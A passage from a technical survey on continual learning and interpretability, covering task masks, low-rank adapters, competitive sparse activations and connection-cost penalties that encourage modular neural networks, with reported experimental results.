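If every parameter in an old task's mask is frozen and the network applies that mask again, it performs the same calculation as when training on that task ended. Its accuracy on the old task therefore cannot fall, however different the later tasks are. This guarantee requires freezing every parameter that affects the output, so after the first task PackNet also freezes the biases and the settings that normalise activations. Hard attention only approximates the guarantee, because its masks are not exactly zeros and ones.

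Choosing the right mask requires the task identity, which van de Ven and colleagues describe as difficult to infer. Wortsman and colleagues identify the task by looking for the mask that makes the network most confident. They first run the network with a mixture of all k masks, each with a coefficient of 1/k. They then use a single gradient calculation to find how the entropy of the output would change with each coefficient. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and about 0.47 bits for 90% and 10%. The method picks the mask whose coefficient, when increased, lowers the entropy fastest.

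Choosing the mask that gives the most confident answer worked with up to 2,500 tasks, each using a different pixel shuffle. But a shuffle changes the whole image, so the wrong mask is unlikely to produce a confident answer. Tasks with similar images would be harder to tell apart, and the method would choose the wrong mask if that mask gave the most confident answer. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) combines supermasks with training that helps the network detect inputs from outside the current task, so that supermasks can be used in class-incremental tests.

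Freezing weights also means that a fixed-size network eventually runs short of free ones. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods based on hard attention work well until a long series of tasks exhausts the network's capacity, then deteriorate sharply. It therefore allows small, controlled changes to weights that earlier tasks have reserved, which gives up the guarantee of zero forgetting. It outperformed the original hard attention method, especially on long series of tasks.

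Finally, frozen weights cannot benefit from later learning. If PackNet learned a better way to detect edges from the cars task, the earlier birds task could not use it, and any mistake learned from the birds task would remain. Whether earlier tasks help later ones depends on the method. PackNet and progressive networks let new tasks use old weights. *ImpressLearn* (2022) argues that supermasks allow no transfer, because each task has its own independent mask. However, Wortsman and colleagues report some transfer when they start the search for a new mask from the average of the old ones, so earlier tasks can at least help find a good mask.

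### Low-rank adapters

Developers of large language models often apply the same principle through *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. They freeze the model and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each task. For a layer with a d × d weight matrix W, the adapter consists of a d × r matrix A and an r × d matrix B, where r is much smaller than d. The layer uses W + AB instead of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

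Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, and loading an old task's adapter restores the model's performance on that task. Someone has to choose which adapter to load, unless a router learns to choose. Adding two adapters to the same model at once can make the tasks interfere again, because each adapter changes the activations that the other receives.

Separate adapters do not share what they learn, but lateral connections can link them. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) does this for robot control by combining low-rank matrices with progressive networks. According to the paper, the original progressive design needs a d × d matrix in every layer for each connection between two columns (one per task), so the number of connection weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. Replacing each matrix with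 a rank-r pair reduces its weight count from d² to 2rd.

Each connection also has a gate, a multiplier that training pushes towards 1 if the old column helps with the new task and towards 0 if it does not. The gates could therefore show which earlier skills a new skill uses. They are less useful for identifying what the robot reuses from those skills, since a single gate scales everything that passes through its connection.

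An adapter separates only what the model learns while training on the adapter's task. When a language model uses an adapter for French legal texts, most of the computation still uses the frozen weights, which all other tasks share and which may be as hard to understand as before.

### What a task mask explains

Unlike the importance scores that elastic weight consolidation and similar methods produce, a mask shows that the parts it selects are sufficient for a task, because the network performs the task using only those parts. Räuker and colleagues write that a subnetwork found by masking "can be causally understood as specializing in that subtask".

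A task's mask can include weights or neurons that the task doesn't need. In PackNet, the mask for the third task includes every weight from the first two, whether or not those weights help. To find out whether the cars task relies on weights from the birds task, a researcher would have to remove those weights and measure the error on cars.

The overlap between two masks means something different in each method:

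- In PackNet, later masks contain earlier ones by design, so overlap shows only the order of training.
- In context-dependent gating, overlap is random. Two unrelated tasks share about 4% of the neurons, and so do two nearly identical ones.
- In hard attention, overlap is learned and can reflect shared processing. But because reusing a neuron is free and using a new one is not, some of the overlap may reflect the penalty.
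- With supermasks, many different masks may perform the same task. If the search starts from the average of old masks, the new mask may also resemble them for that reason alone.

Even for learned masks, overlap is meaningful only if it exceeds what chance would produce. If one task uses 30% of the neurons and another uses 50%, two random masks of those sizes would share 15% of all neurons on average.

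Serrà and colleagues use their masks to monitor how much of the network is occupied and what percentage of one task's weights a later task reuses. When they trained on single datasets with a stronger penalty, the network needed only 1.2% of its weights to recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it needed 21.4%, and accuracy fell from 52.7% to 49.1%. A smaller subnetwork gives a person less to inspect, but these measurements do not show what any of its neurons detect.

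A mask identifies only the task that a weight or neuron is assigned to, and PackNet uses one mask for all 200 kinds of bird. A neuron reserved for birds can therefore still be polysemantic, and reserving neurons might make this more likely. If the birds task needs 1,000 features but can use only 400 neurons, it has to store several features per neuron or leave some out. Dividing the network more finely would require finer labels, for example from methods that choose which weights each type of data may update.

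A shared neuron can also respond to different things in different tasks. In hard attention, later training may adjust the weight from a new neuron to an old one, because the old task never activates the new neuron. When the new task runs, the old neuron receives this extra input and may respond differently. The same happens in PackNet, where one feature map can contain weights from several tasks. Mallya and Lazebnik point out that their network therefore cannot run all its tasks at once. They also tried reserving whole feature maps, which would avoid the problem, but could remove only about 30% of them without substantially reducing accuracy on ImageNet. This left so little room in the early layers that the error on birds was 35.73%, hardly better than training only a new output layer.

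Progressive networks make it easier to see what tasks share, because the old columns never change. Rusu and colleagues measured how sensitive an agent's choices were to small changes in the activations of each column. When an agent moved from ordinary Pong to a horizontally flipped version, it reused the old column's early visual layers but largely relearned the later layer that used the positions of the ball and paddle. The original agent effectively used only one of the eight feature maps in the first layer, and the two-column agents used it again. That map's filter appeared sufficient to detect both the ball's motion and the paddle's position. The frozen columns made this comparison possible, but Rusu and colleagues still had to examine the filter and its activations to learn what it did.

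## Making neurons compete so that few respond to each input

A network can also keep tasks separate without masks or frozen weights if only a few neurons respond to each input. A gradient step does not change the weights of an inactive neuron, so when two inputs activate different neurons, training on one does not overwrite the weights that the other uses in that layer. In the methods below, neurons or groups of neurons compete to be active, and most of these methods do not need a list of tasks.

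### Why fewer active neurons means less interference

In the network that scored zebras and cars, neuron B was inactive for the car, so the weight leaving B got no gradient. The weights entering an inactive neuron get no gradient either, because changing them slightly would leave its activation at zero and so would not affect the loss.

If a layer has N neurons and each input activates k of them at random, two inputs share k × k / N active neurons on average. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two inputs that each activate 500 neurons share about 250 of them, or half. If each input activates only 50, they share about 2.5, or 5%.

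Real inputs are not random, though, and a task contains many of them. If every input activated its own random 50 neurons, 100 inputs would together activate more than 99% of the layer, and training on them could change almost every weight. Sparse activity protects an old task only if inputs from the same task tend to activate the same neurons and inputs from other tasks activate different ones.

Competition can achieve this in the toy network. Suppose that only the more active of neurons A and B passes on its activation. The zebra activates B more strongly than A (1 against 0.5), while the car activates only A. Training on the zebra raises B's output weight to 1, training on the car lowers A's to 0, and both scores become correct. Neuron A also becomes easier to interpret. Its weighted sum still responds to both stripes and wheels, but B's activation is higher when a picture has stripes and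 no wheels, so A is now active only when there are wheels.

### Activation sharpening

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) argued that networks forget because different inputs activate overlapping sets of hidden neurons. He measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of the two activations for each neuron and averaging these values over the layer. If one input produces activations of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3.

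His remedy, *activation sharpening*, adds a step to ordinary training:

1. Run an input through the hidden layer and find the k most active neurons.
2. Raise the activation A of each of these to A + α(1 − A), and lower every other activation to A − αA.
3. Treat the differences as errors, and adjust the weights entering the hidden layer to reduce them.
4. Run the input through the whole network again and take an ordinary gradient step.

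French set α to 0.2, so an activation of 0.6 among the top k rises to 0.68, and one of 0.5 outside the top k falls to 0.4. Activations in his network came close to 0 but were rarely exactly 0, so sharpening reduced unwanted weight changes without eliminating them.

French trained a network with eight hidden neurons on eleven associations, then on a new one, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. Over 20 runs, the average was 330 cycles without sharpening, 81 when he sharpened one neuron, 53 with two and 175 with three. Sharpening four or more brought no real benefit.

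The best number of active neurons, k, agrees with French's suggestion to use the smallest k that allows more distinct sets of k neurons than there are inputs. For eleven associations and eight neurons, this gives k = 2, because there are only eight sets of one neuron but 28 sets of two. If too few neurons are active, unrelated inputs have to share them.

Relearning time measures memory only indirectly. French reports that the network did very badly when he first retested the old association, so the experiment is stronger evidence of faster relearning than of retention. He also expected sharpening to weaken generalisation but had not yet measured this effect.

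### Winner-take-all layers and sparse distributed memory

A *winner-take-all* layer sets the activations of losing neurons to zero. It usually keeps the k largest activations in the layer, but another version divides the layer into small groups and holds a separate competition in each. Srivastava and colleagues tested the grouped version in 2013, but only on handwritten digits split into two tasks, with the task identity given.

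Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, found that silencing most neurons was not enough to prevent forgetting. They started from a model of biological memory by Pentti Kanerva, which stores each pattern in the neurons whose "addresses" lie closest to it. They turned this model into a trainable network with one hidden layer, in which a neuron's incoming weights serve as its address:

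1. Scale the input, and the list of weights entering each neuron, to length 1. Allow no negative weights and no biases. A neuron's activation then measures only how closely its weights point in the same direction as the input.
2. Find the (k + 1)-th largest activation, I, and replace every activation a with max(a − I, 0).
3. Take a gradient step, which changes only the weights of the k neurons that are still active.

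For example, if k = 2 and the activations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the layer subtracts 0.6 and passes on 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.

The scaling prevents a few neurons with large weights from winning for nearly every input. When Bricken and colleagues left it out, each new task overwrote the same small group of neurons.

A related problem is the *dead neuron*. A neuron whose starting weights lie far from all the data never wins, so it gets no gradient and can never start to win. New tasks then have fewer neurons to spread over and overwrite more of the ones that old tasks use. Bricken and colleagues therefore begin pretraining with every neuron active and lower k gradually:

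k after t passes = k_start − t × (k_start − k_target) / s

Here s is the number of passes through the data over which k falls to its target, where it then stays. With 1,000 neurons, a target of 10 and s = 100, 505 neurons are still active after 50 passes. All the neurons have moved towards the data by the time the competition becomes severe.

A silent neuron's weights stay fixed only when training uses plain gradient steps. Adam and several other common algorithms instead move each weight according to a running average of its recent gradients. That average does not drop to zero when a neuron falls silent, so the neuron's weights keep changing. Bricken and colleagues call this *stale momentum*.

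They tested the method on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and never gave the network the task identity. A separate frozen network first compressed each picture into 256 numbers, and they had already trained the hidden layer on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on all ten classes after the fifth task, for networks with 10,000 hidden neurons.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
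| No safeguard | 21% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 44% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65% |
| Memory-aware synapses | 67% |
| Sparse distributed memory, k = 10 | 71% |
| Fruit-fly model, k = 32 | 82% |
| Sparse distributed memory and elastic weight consolidation | 86% |
| All tasks together | 93% |

Shen and colleagues' fruit-fly model, based on part of the insect's brain, also uses a winner-take-all layer but never changes the weights entering it. It trained for one pass per task and the other networks for 2,000, so their results are not strictly comparable.

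Elastic weight consolidation did far better here than in the class-incremental test by van de Ven and colleagues, where it reached about 21% accuracy on handwritten digits. Bricken and colleagues credit careful tuning, including a change to the output layer that keeps gradients from vanishing. The pretrained inputs may also have helped every method in the table. The result of combining competition with weight penalties suggests that they address different parts of the problem, since competition limits which neurons a new task can change and the penalty limits how far their weights move.

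The method's score fell sharply when single components were removed or changed. With 1,000 neurons and k = 10, the full method scored 63%. It scored 38% when the layer set the losers to zero but did not subtract I from the winners, and 35% when k started at its final value. With Adam it scored 23%. Without the scaling to length 1, or with biases in either layer, it scored 20%, about the same as the network with no safeguard in the table.

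Bricken and colleagues could not get the method to work while the network that supplied its inputs was still learning. Many neurons died, probably because the inputs kept shifting away from them. The good results thus depend on fixed features, but learning those features is most of what a deep network has to do. Very sparse layers also reduced accuracy outside continual learning.

They report that the neurons' weights are often highly interpretable when the layer trains directly on CIFAR-10 images. A person can view these weights as an image. In a deeper layer, the inputs are other neurons' activations, so a person can't read the weights this way.

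### Letting context influence which neurons win

In the layers described so far, the input alone determines which neurons win. Two tasks with similar inputs will therefore activate similar neurons even if they need different answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Iyer, Grewal and colleagues, 2022) added a second signal, the context, which can change the winners for the same input. The context signal is modelled on *active dendrites*, branches of biological neurons that make a cell more likely to fire when they detect a pattern.

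Each artificial neuron has its usual weights w and bias b, plus several "dendritic segments", each with its own list of weights uⱼ. For an input x and a context c, it computes:

activation = (w · x + b) × σ(d)

Here σ(d) again lies between 0 and 1, and d is the uⱼ · c with the largest absolute value, including its sign. A winner-take-all rule then keeps only the k most active neurons in the layer.

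Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 2. If the context for one task gives its two segments values of 3 and −1, d = 3 and the activation is about 1.91. If another context gives −3 and 1, d = −3 and the activation is about 0.09, so the neuron will probably lose. A gradient step changes only the winning neurons and, of each winner's segments, only the one that supplied d.

Iyer and colleagues tested the design on pixel shuffles of handwritten digits. They used the average of each shuffle's training images as its context. At test time the network received no task identity and used the stored average closest to the test image. Accuracy was 94.6% after 10 tasks and 81.4% after 100. When the network also had to detect task changes during training, accuracy was 94.3% and 76.9%. Adding synaptic intelligence raised accuracy on 100 tasks to 91.6%, and only this combination supports the paper's claim of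 more than 90%.

These figures lie between those for context-dependent gating, which scored 61.4% on 100 shuffles by itself and 95.4% when combined with synaptic intelligence. Active dendrites do well on a harder version of the problem, because gating needs the task identity at test time and they do not. But shuffling the pixels gives each task a distinctive average image. Bricken and colleagues found that active dendrites failed to generalise to class-incremental learning, even on ordinary handwritten digits split into groups.

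Using the context also makes the network much larger. For 100 tasks, each of the 4,096 hidden neurons has 100 segments with 784 weights each, which makes about 321 million weights in total. The rest of the network has fewer than 6 million. Tasks share neurons, but each new task still adds parameters because the number of segments grows with the number of tasks.

In another experiment, networks learned to control a simulated robot arm on ten interleaved tasks, with the task identity given as context. The network with active dendrites succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a standard network that received the same information and had about 500,000 more weights. Because the tasks were interleaved, the experiment measured interference during joint training, not forgetting.

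Iyer and colleagues also recorded how often neurons in the second hidden layer were active during each task. Most of the 64 neurons they plotted were frequently active in only a few tasks, which is evidence of selectivity. They did not ablate the neurons to test whether each group mattered only for its own tasks.

### The softmax linear unit

Competition might also make individual neurons easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at the AI company Anthropic by changing the activation function of language models. If xᵢ is neuron i's weighted sum, their function is:

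SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons in the layer, so the share of its value that each neuron keeps depends on how it compares with the others. A feature that occupies one neuron, with weighted sums of (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, with weighted sums of (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training should therefore favour features that line up with single neurons over features in superposition.

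This competition is softer than winner-take-all. Losing neurons keep small activations, so gradient steps can still change their weights. Elhage and colleagues did not test for forgetting.

On its own, the new function made models perform as though they were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding *layer normalisation*, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. With it, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

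To compare the neurons, some of the researchers rated 60 from each model without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater had one or two minutes to look for a pattern in about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Part of the gain may have come from the normalisation, because a 16-layer model with the normalisation but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the model with neither change and the model with both.

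The normalisation divides a layer's outputs by their spread, so it turns (0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01) into the same result as (2, 1, 0, 1). The network can therefore store a feature as small activations across many neurons, which the normalisation then scales up. The raters looked at the strongest activations before normalisation, where such a feature would hardly be visible.

Elhage and colleagues found signs that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the passages that activated the neuron weakly were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and covered a single neuron, but it is consistent with performance dropping without normalisation and recovering with it. Some features may have become hidden rather than clearer, and they may now be harder to study than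 in an ordinary model.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the ratings, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. The note refers readers to a different approach, used in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which left the model unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract features from its activations.

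### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, moved the competition from single neurons to modules. Their main experiments used a small image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons after its convolutional layers. They divided one of these layers into modules, usually four, without deciding what any module should handle. For each image x, the method works as follows:

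1. Compute the energy of each module k, Eₖ(x), as the square root of the sum of its squared activations, plus a tiny constant.
2. Turn the energies into probabilities:

   qₖ(x) = exp(Eₖ(x) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(Eⱼ(x) / τ)

   The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest energy.
3. Pass on the output of the module with the highest energy and set the others to zero. This *top-1* rule applies both in training and at test time.
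4. Add two entropy terms to the usual classification loss:

   loss = classification loss + α × (average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄))

H is again entropy, the measure of uncertainty. The average runs over the images in a batch, q̄ is the batch's average probability for each module, and α is 0.1. The first term rewards a confident choice for each image, and the second rewards using all modules equally over the batch. Without the second term, one module might win for every image and leave the others unused.

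Together, the terms lower the loss only when the choices of module are confident and vary between images. With two images and two modules, for example, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for the other give an average entropy of 0.33 and an entropy of the average of 0.69, so the terms add up to −0.37. If both images have (0.9, 0.1), or both have (0.5, 0.5), the terms cancel to 0.

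The entropy terms do not use the class labels. If inputs from particular classes come to activate mainly particular modules, it is because this division suits both the classification loss and the competition.

In the version that Rossigneux and Haroun used for most results, the modules have soft borders. The neurons lie on a ring, and each belongs mostly to the nearest module. Training adjusts the modules' widths but keeps their total fixed. With four modules, this raised the mutual information between class and module from 0.409 to 0.638 and hardly affected accuracy. But a neuron near a border belongs partly to two modules, so it stays partly active when either one wins.

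The main results come from ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with four modules in the second hidden layer. For comparison, Rossigneux and Haroun trained an ordinary network and one with a penalty that concentrates the weights within preset groups. Mutual information is in nats, and its maximum with four modules is about 1.39.

| Network | Accuracy | Class–module mutual information |
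|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Weight-clustered | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| Sparse competitive modules | 57.84% | 0.649 |

The choice of module thus carried about 18 times as much information about the class as in the ordinary network, while accuracy was about one percentage point lower. The modules also partly matched categories that people recognise, as classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 modules, mutual information rose to 1.297 and accuracy fell to 56.81%, compared with 51.00% for a network with a learned router and the same number of modules.

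Training with the top-1 rule was necessary for the modules to work alone. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the entropy terms but left all modules active during training. The energies still came to reflect the classes, but the network did worse when only one module could respond at test time. A module can therefore be the most active one for dogs and still depend on the others to recognise them.

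To test whether the modules had a causal role, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that won most often for it. They then ablated one module at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's classes with the drop on all other classes. The drops and the gaps between them are in percentage points.

| Network | Hidden layer | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
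|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Weight-clustered | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Sparse competitive modules | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Weight-clustered | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Sparse competitive modules | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

The competitive network's choice of module was far more informative, but this did not bring a larger causal gap at the second layer. The gap there was almost the same as the ordinary network's and half the weight-clustered network's. At the third layer, the competitive network had the largest gap of the three.

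The ablation figures come from one run of each network, with modules in both layers, separate from the runs that produced the accuracy figures above. In a competitive network with the same random seed and the same two layers divided, the mutual information between module choice and class was 0.615 at the second layer and 0.307 at the third. The second layer had the higher mutual information but the smaller causal gap, so the correlational measure and the ablation test give different answers about which layer is more specialised.

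The networks can also be compared by the ratio of the damage instead of the gap. At the second layer, removing a competitive module hurt its own classes about 2.0 times as much as the others, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary network and 2.4 times in the weight-clustered one. The weight-clustered network also divided the classes very unevenly. One module had 69 of the 100 classes at the second layer and 86 at the third, while each competitive module had between 23 and 28. Ablation also affects the networks differently, because removing a module from an ordinary network takes away some active neurons for every image, while a competitive module contributes mainly to the images it wins.

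Rossigneux and Haroun did not test continual learning, and two parts of their method could hinder it. The entropy terms depend on the energies of all modules, including those that the top-1 rule switches off, so a gradient step can still change the weights of switched-off modules. The balance term also rewards the network for using all the modules in every batch. If the network were trained on a new task alone, this term would push the new images into modules that older classes depend on.

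## Penalising connections so that modules form

Competition limits which neurons respond to an input but does not restrict the connections between them. Designers can restrict these directly by penalising connections during training, so that a network keeps only those necessary for its task. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers also tested whether the resulting modules reduce forgetting.

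### Evolving networks with a connection cost

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a possible explanation for modular brains. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so natural selection should favour brains that do the same job with less wiring. They simulated this selection with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes randomly altered copies of the networks in a population, keeps those that score best and repeats this for many generations.

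The networks received an eight-pixel "retina" as input and had to report whether both its left and right halves contained target patterns. A network can solve this task by processing each half separately and combining the results. In one condition, selection rewarded only correct answers, while in the other it also rewarded a lower total connection cost. Networks evolved with the connection cost were more modular and adapted faster when the task changed.

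Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) then tested forgetting in *Neural modularity helps organisms evolve to learn new skills without forgetting old skills*. Their simulated animals had to learn during their lifetimes which foods were nutritious and which poisonous, and the foods changed with the season. Some neurons could speed up or slow down learning in other parts of the network. With a connection cost, the networks that evolved were more modular, learned new associations faster and retained more of the old ones.

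This supports the claim that a connection cost can reduce forgetting, but it does not isolate modularity as the cause. The connection cost also made the networks sparser and tended to produce a separate module for reward signals. Evolution also selected for memory directly, because an animal that forgot the summer foods scored worse when summer returned. Gradient training on one task after another has no such selection. Both experiments used very small networks, so their results may not carry over to networks with millions of weights.

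### Placing neurons in space

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, adapted the connection cost to gradient training. They point out that ordinary training gives related neurons no reason to sit together, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights. Their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, removes this symmetry by giving each neuron a position:

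1. Arrange each layer as a row of evenly spaced neurons, and stack the rows.
2. Add a cost to the loss for every weight, proportional to its size and to the distance it spans.
3. At regular intervals, such as every 200 training steps, find the neurons in each layer with the largest total incoming and outgoing weights. Let each of them trade places with the neuron in its layer that gives the largest cut in cost, if any trade helps.

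The full loss is:

loss = prediction error + λ × ( Σ dᵢⱼ × |wᵢⱼ| + y × Σ |bᵢ| )

dᵢⱼ = A × |xᵢ − xⱼ| + y

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, bᵢ is a neuron's bias, and x is a neuron's position along its row, from 0 to 1. The constant y is the gap between rows, A controls how much sideways distance matters, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the method becomes an ordinary penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

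Suppose that a layer has neuron P at the left end (x = 0) and neuron Q at the right end (x = 1), with A = 2 and y = 0.1. P is linked to an input and an output at the right end, and Q to an input and an output at the left end, all with a weight of 1. Each of the four links has a length of 2 × 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the total penalty is 8.4. If P and Q swap positions and keep their weights, each link has a length of 0.1 and the total penalty falls to 0.4.

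The swap does not change what the network computes, because each neuron keeps its connections. Gradient steps alone might never reach the arrangement with the lower penalty, because they would have to weaken useful connections before the replacements worked.

### What the layouts revealed

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small tasks whose structure they knew, and drew each trained network as a diagram with thicker lines for larger weights. In one task, the network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two separate parts. In another, it had to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one layer kept only three active neurons, one for each square. In a third task, the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, whose activation closely tracked the sum under the square root.

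In these cases, a person can guess from the diagram what each part does and check the guess against the neuron's activations. But visible modules do not always have separate functions. A network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 formed three parallel modules. Removing one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this arrangement to majority voting. No two modules could reliably find the answer without the third, so the inputs were not divided among the modules.

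The layout also depended on chance. Adding random changes with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably altered the later layers of the trained network. The overall tree-like pattern survived, but someone who had worked out one network's wiring would have to check whether it held in the next.

The penalty had little effect on accuracy, but it raised the error on the formulas considerably in relative terms.

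| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with separate inputs | Error | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared squares | Error | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Error | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition with remainder | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The errors on the last two formula tasks rose about eightfold and elevenfold but stayed small. Liu and colleagues caution that they tested the method only on toy problems and do not know whether it works at a larger scale.

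### Does it help automated tools find circuits?

A diagram that a person can read is useful only for small networks. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) therefore tested whether the method also helps software find circuits. Nainani trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits in five ways, including with no penalty, with a penalty on weight size alone and with brain-inspired modular training.

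The search used *activation patching*. To look for a circuit that detects circles, the software ran the network on an 8 and on a 3, which has a similar shape but no closed loops. It then copied one neuron's activation from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3 and measured how close the output came to the output for the 8. The neurons that brought the output closest formed the circuit. A second search looked for a circuit that detects straight lines, using pairs such as 4 and 9.

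The table shows how far each circuit's output was from the full network's (lower is better) and how long the search took. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training method | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Time, circles | Time, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s |
| Penalty on weight size | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s |
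| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s |

Penalising the size of the weights produced most of the improvement in circuit quality. Also penalising distance and swapping neurons gave a clear additional benefit for circles, but the benefit for lines was well within the margin of error. The search was only about 2% faster than in the network without a penalty, and the swaps raised the memory needed for training by about half.

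The circuits were also sparser, partly because the whole network was sparser. For circles, 98.6% of the possible links were absent, compared with 95.5% when the penalty covered only the size of the weights. Nainani warns that a very sparse network might have to use each remaining neuron for several unrelated features, but did not test whether this happened. The confidence intervals come from resampling images, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

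### Finding modules and testing what they do

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agents moved around small grids and had to reach either a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or the correct one of two keys. The network that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

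They replaced each weight's penalty with a logarithm, roughly log(1 + distance × |w|). At a distance of 1, two weights of size 1 have a total penalty of 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39, while one weight of size 2 has a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The ordinary penalty would be the same in both cases, so the logarithm more strongly encourages concentrating the network's computation in a few strong connections.

To find modules without relying on a person's eye, Soligo and colleagues start with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that looks for groups with more internal connections than chance would produce. By itself, it often cut one module into pieces at the borders between layers. Their version therefore merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first is the *isolation* of the groups:

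isolation = weight inside the group / (weight inside the group + weight crossing its border)

They average this over all groups. The second score measures how well the groups match a separate grouping based on which neurons' activations rise and fall together.

The detected modules corresponded to directions of movement, such as one for left and right and another for up and down. To check this, Soligo and colleagues effectively disabled individual modules by setting all their parameters to −50. In the three-dimensional grid, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 95%. The separation was less even with a weaker penalty, where disabling the two modules cut the corresponding moves by 91% and 42%.

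Part of this result follows from the wiring. If a module contains the outputs for "up" and "down", setting its parameters to a large negative number suppresses those actions whatever the rest of the module does. A more informative result is that the proportion of moves ending in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. The remaining modules could still make sound decisions, which suggests that they worked independently.

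Soligo and colleagues also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. Before any change, up and down moves in the key task succeeded 37 times for every failure. Disabling the relevant module lowered this to 9 successes for every failure, and reversing its signs lowered it to 1 success for every 103 failures. The module therefore affected which way the agent moved as well as how often.

At the penalty strength where modules emerged, the agents' success rate fell by about 11% and 13% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in the key task. These networks had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty, and training took 17% longer.

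The method also exposed a flaw in an agent that played Pong. The network formed a single module, but its few remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a useful shortcut that fails if the opponent changes its strategy. Other researchers had already noticed this problem. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agents, which then performed only slightly worse.

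### Penalising links between groups

A penalty can also target modularity directly, without assigning positions to neurons. Filan and colleagues used the normalised cut to measure clustering in ordinary networks, and tried two ways to increase that clustering.

Their penalty uses a set of numbers computed from all the links, the eigenvalues of the graph's *normalised Laplacian*. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second is also 0 if the network falls into two unconnected parts, and it is small if only weak links join them. In the earlier four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 when links within groups have weight 0.9 and those between groups have weight 0.1, and it is 1 when all the links are equal. Penalising the second, third and fourth eigenvalues therefore encourages a network to divide into four parts, but training determines which neurons belong to each part.

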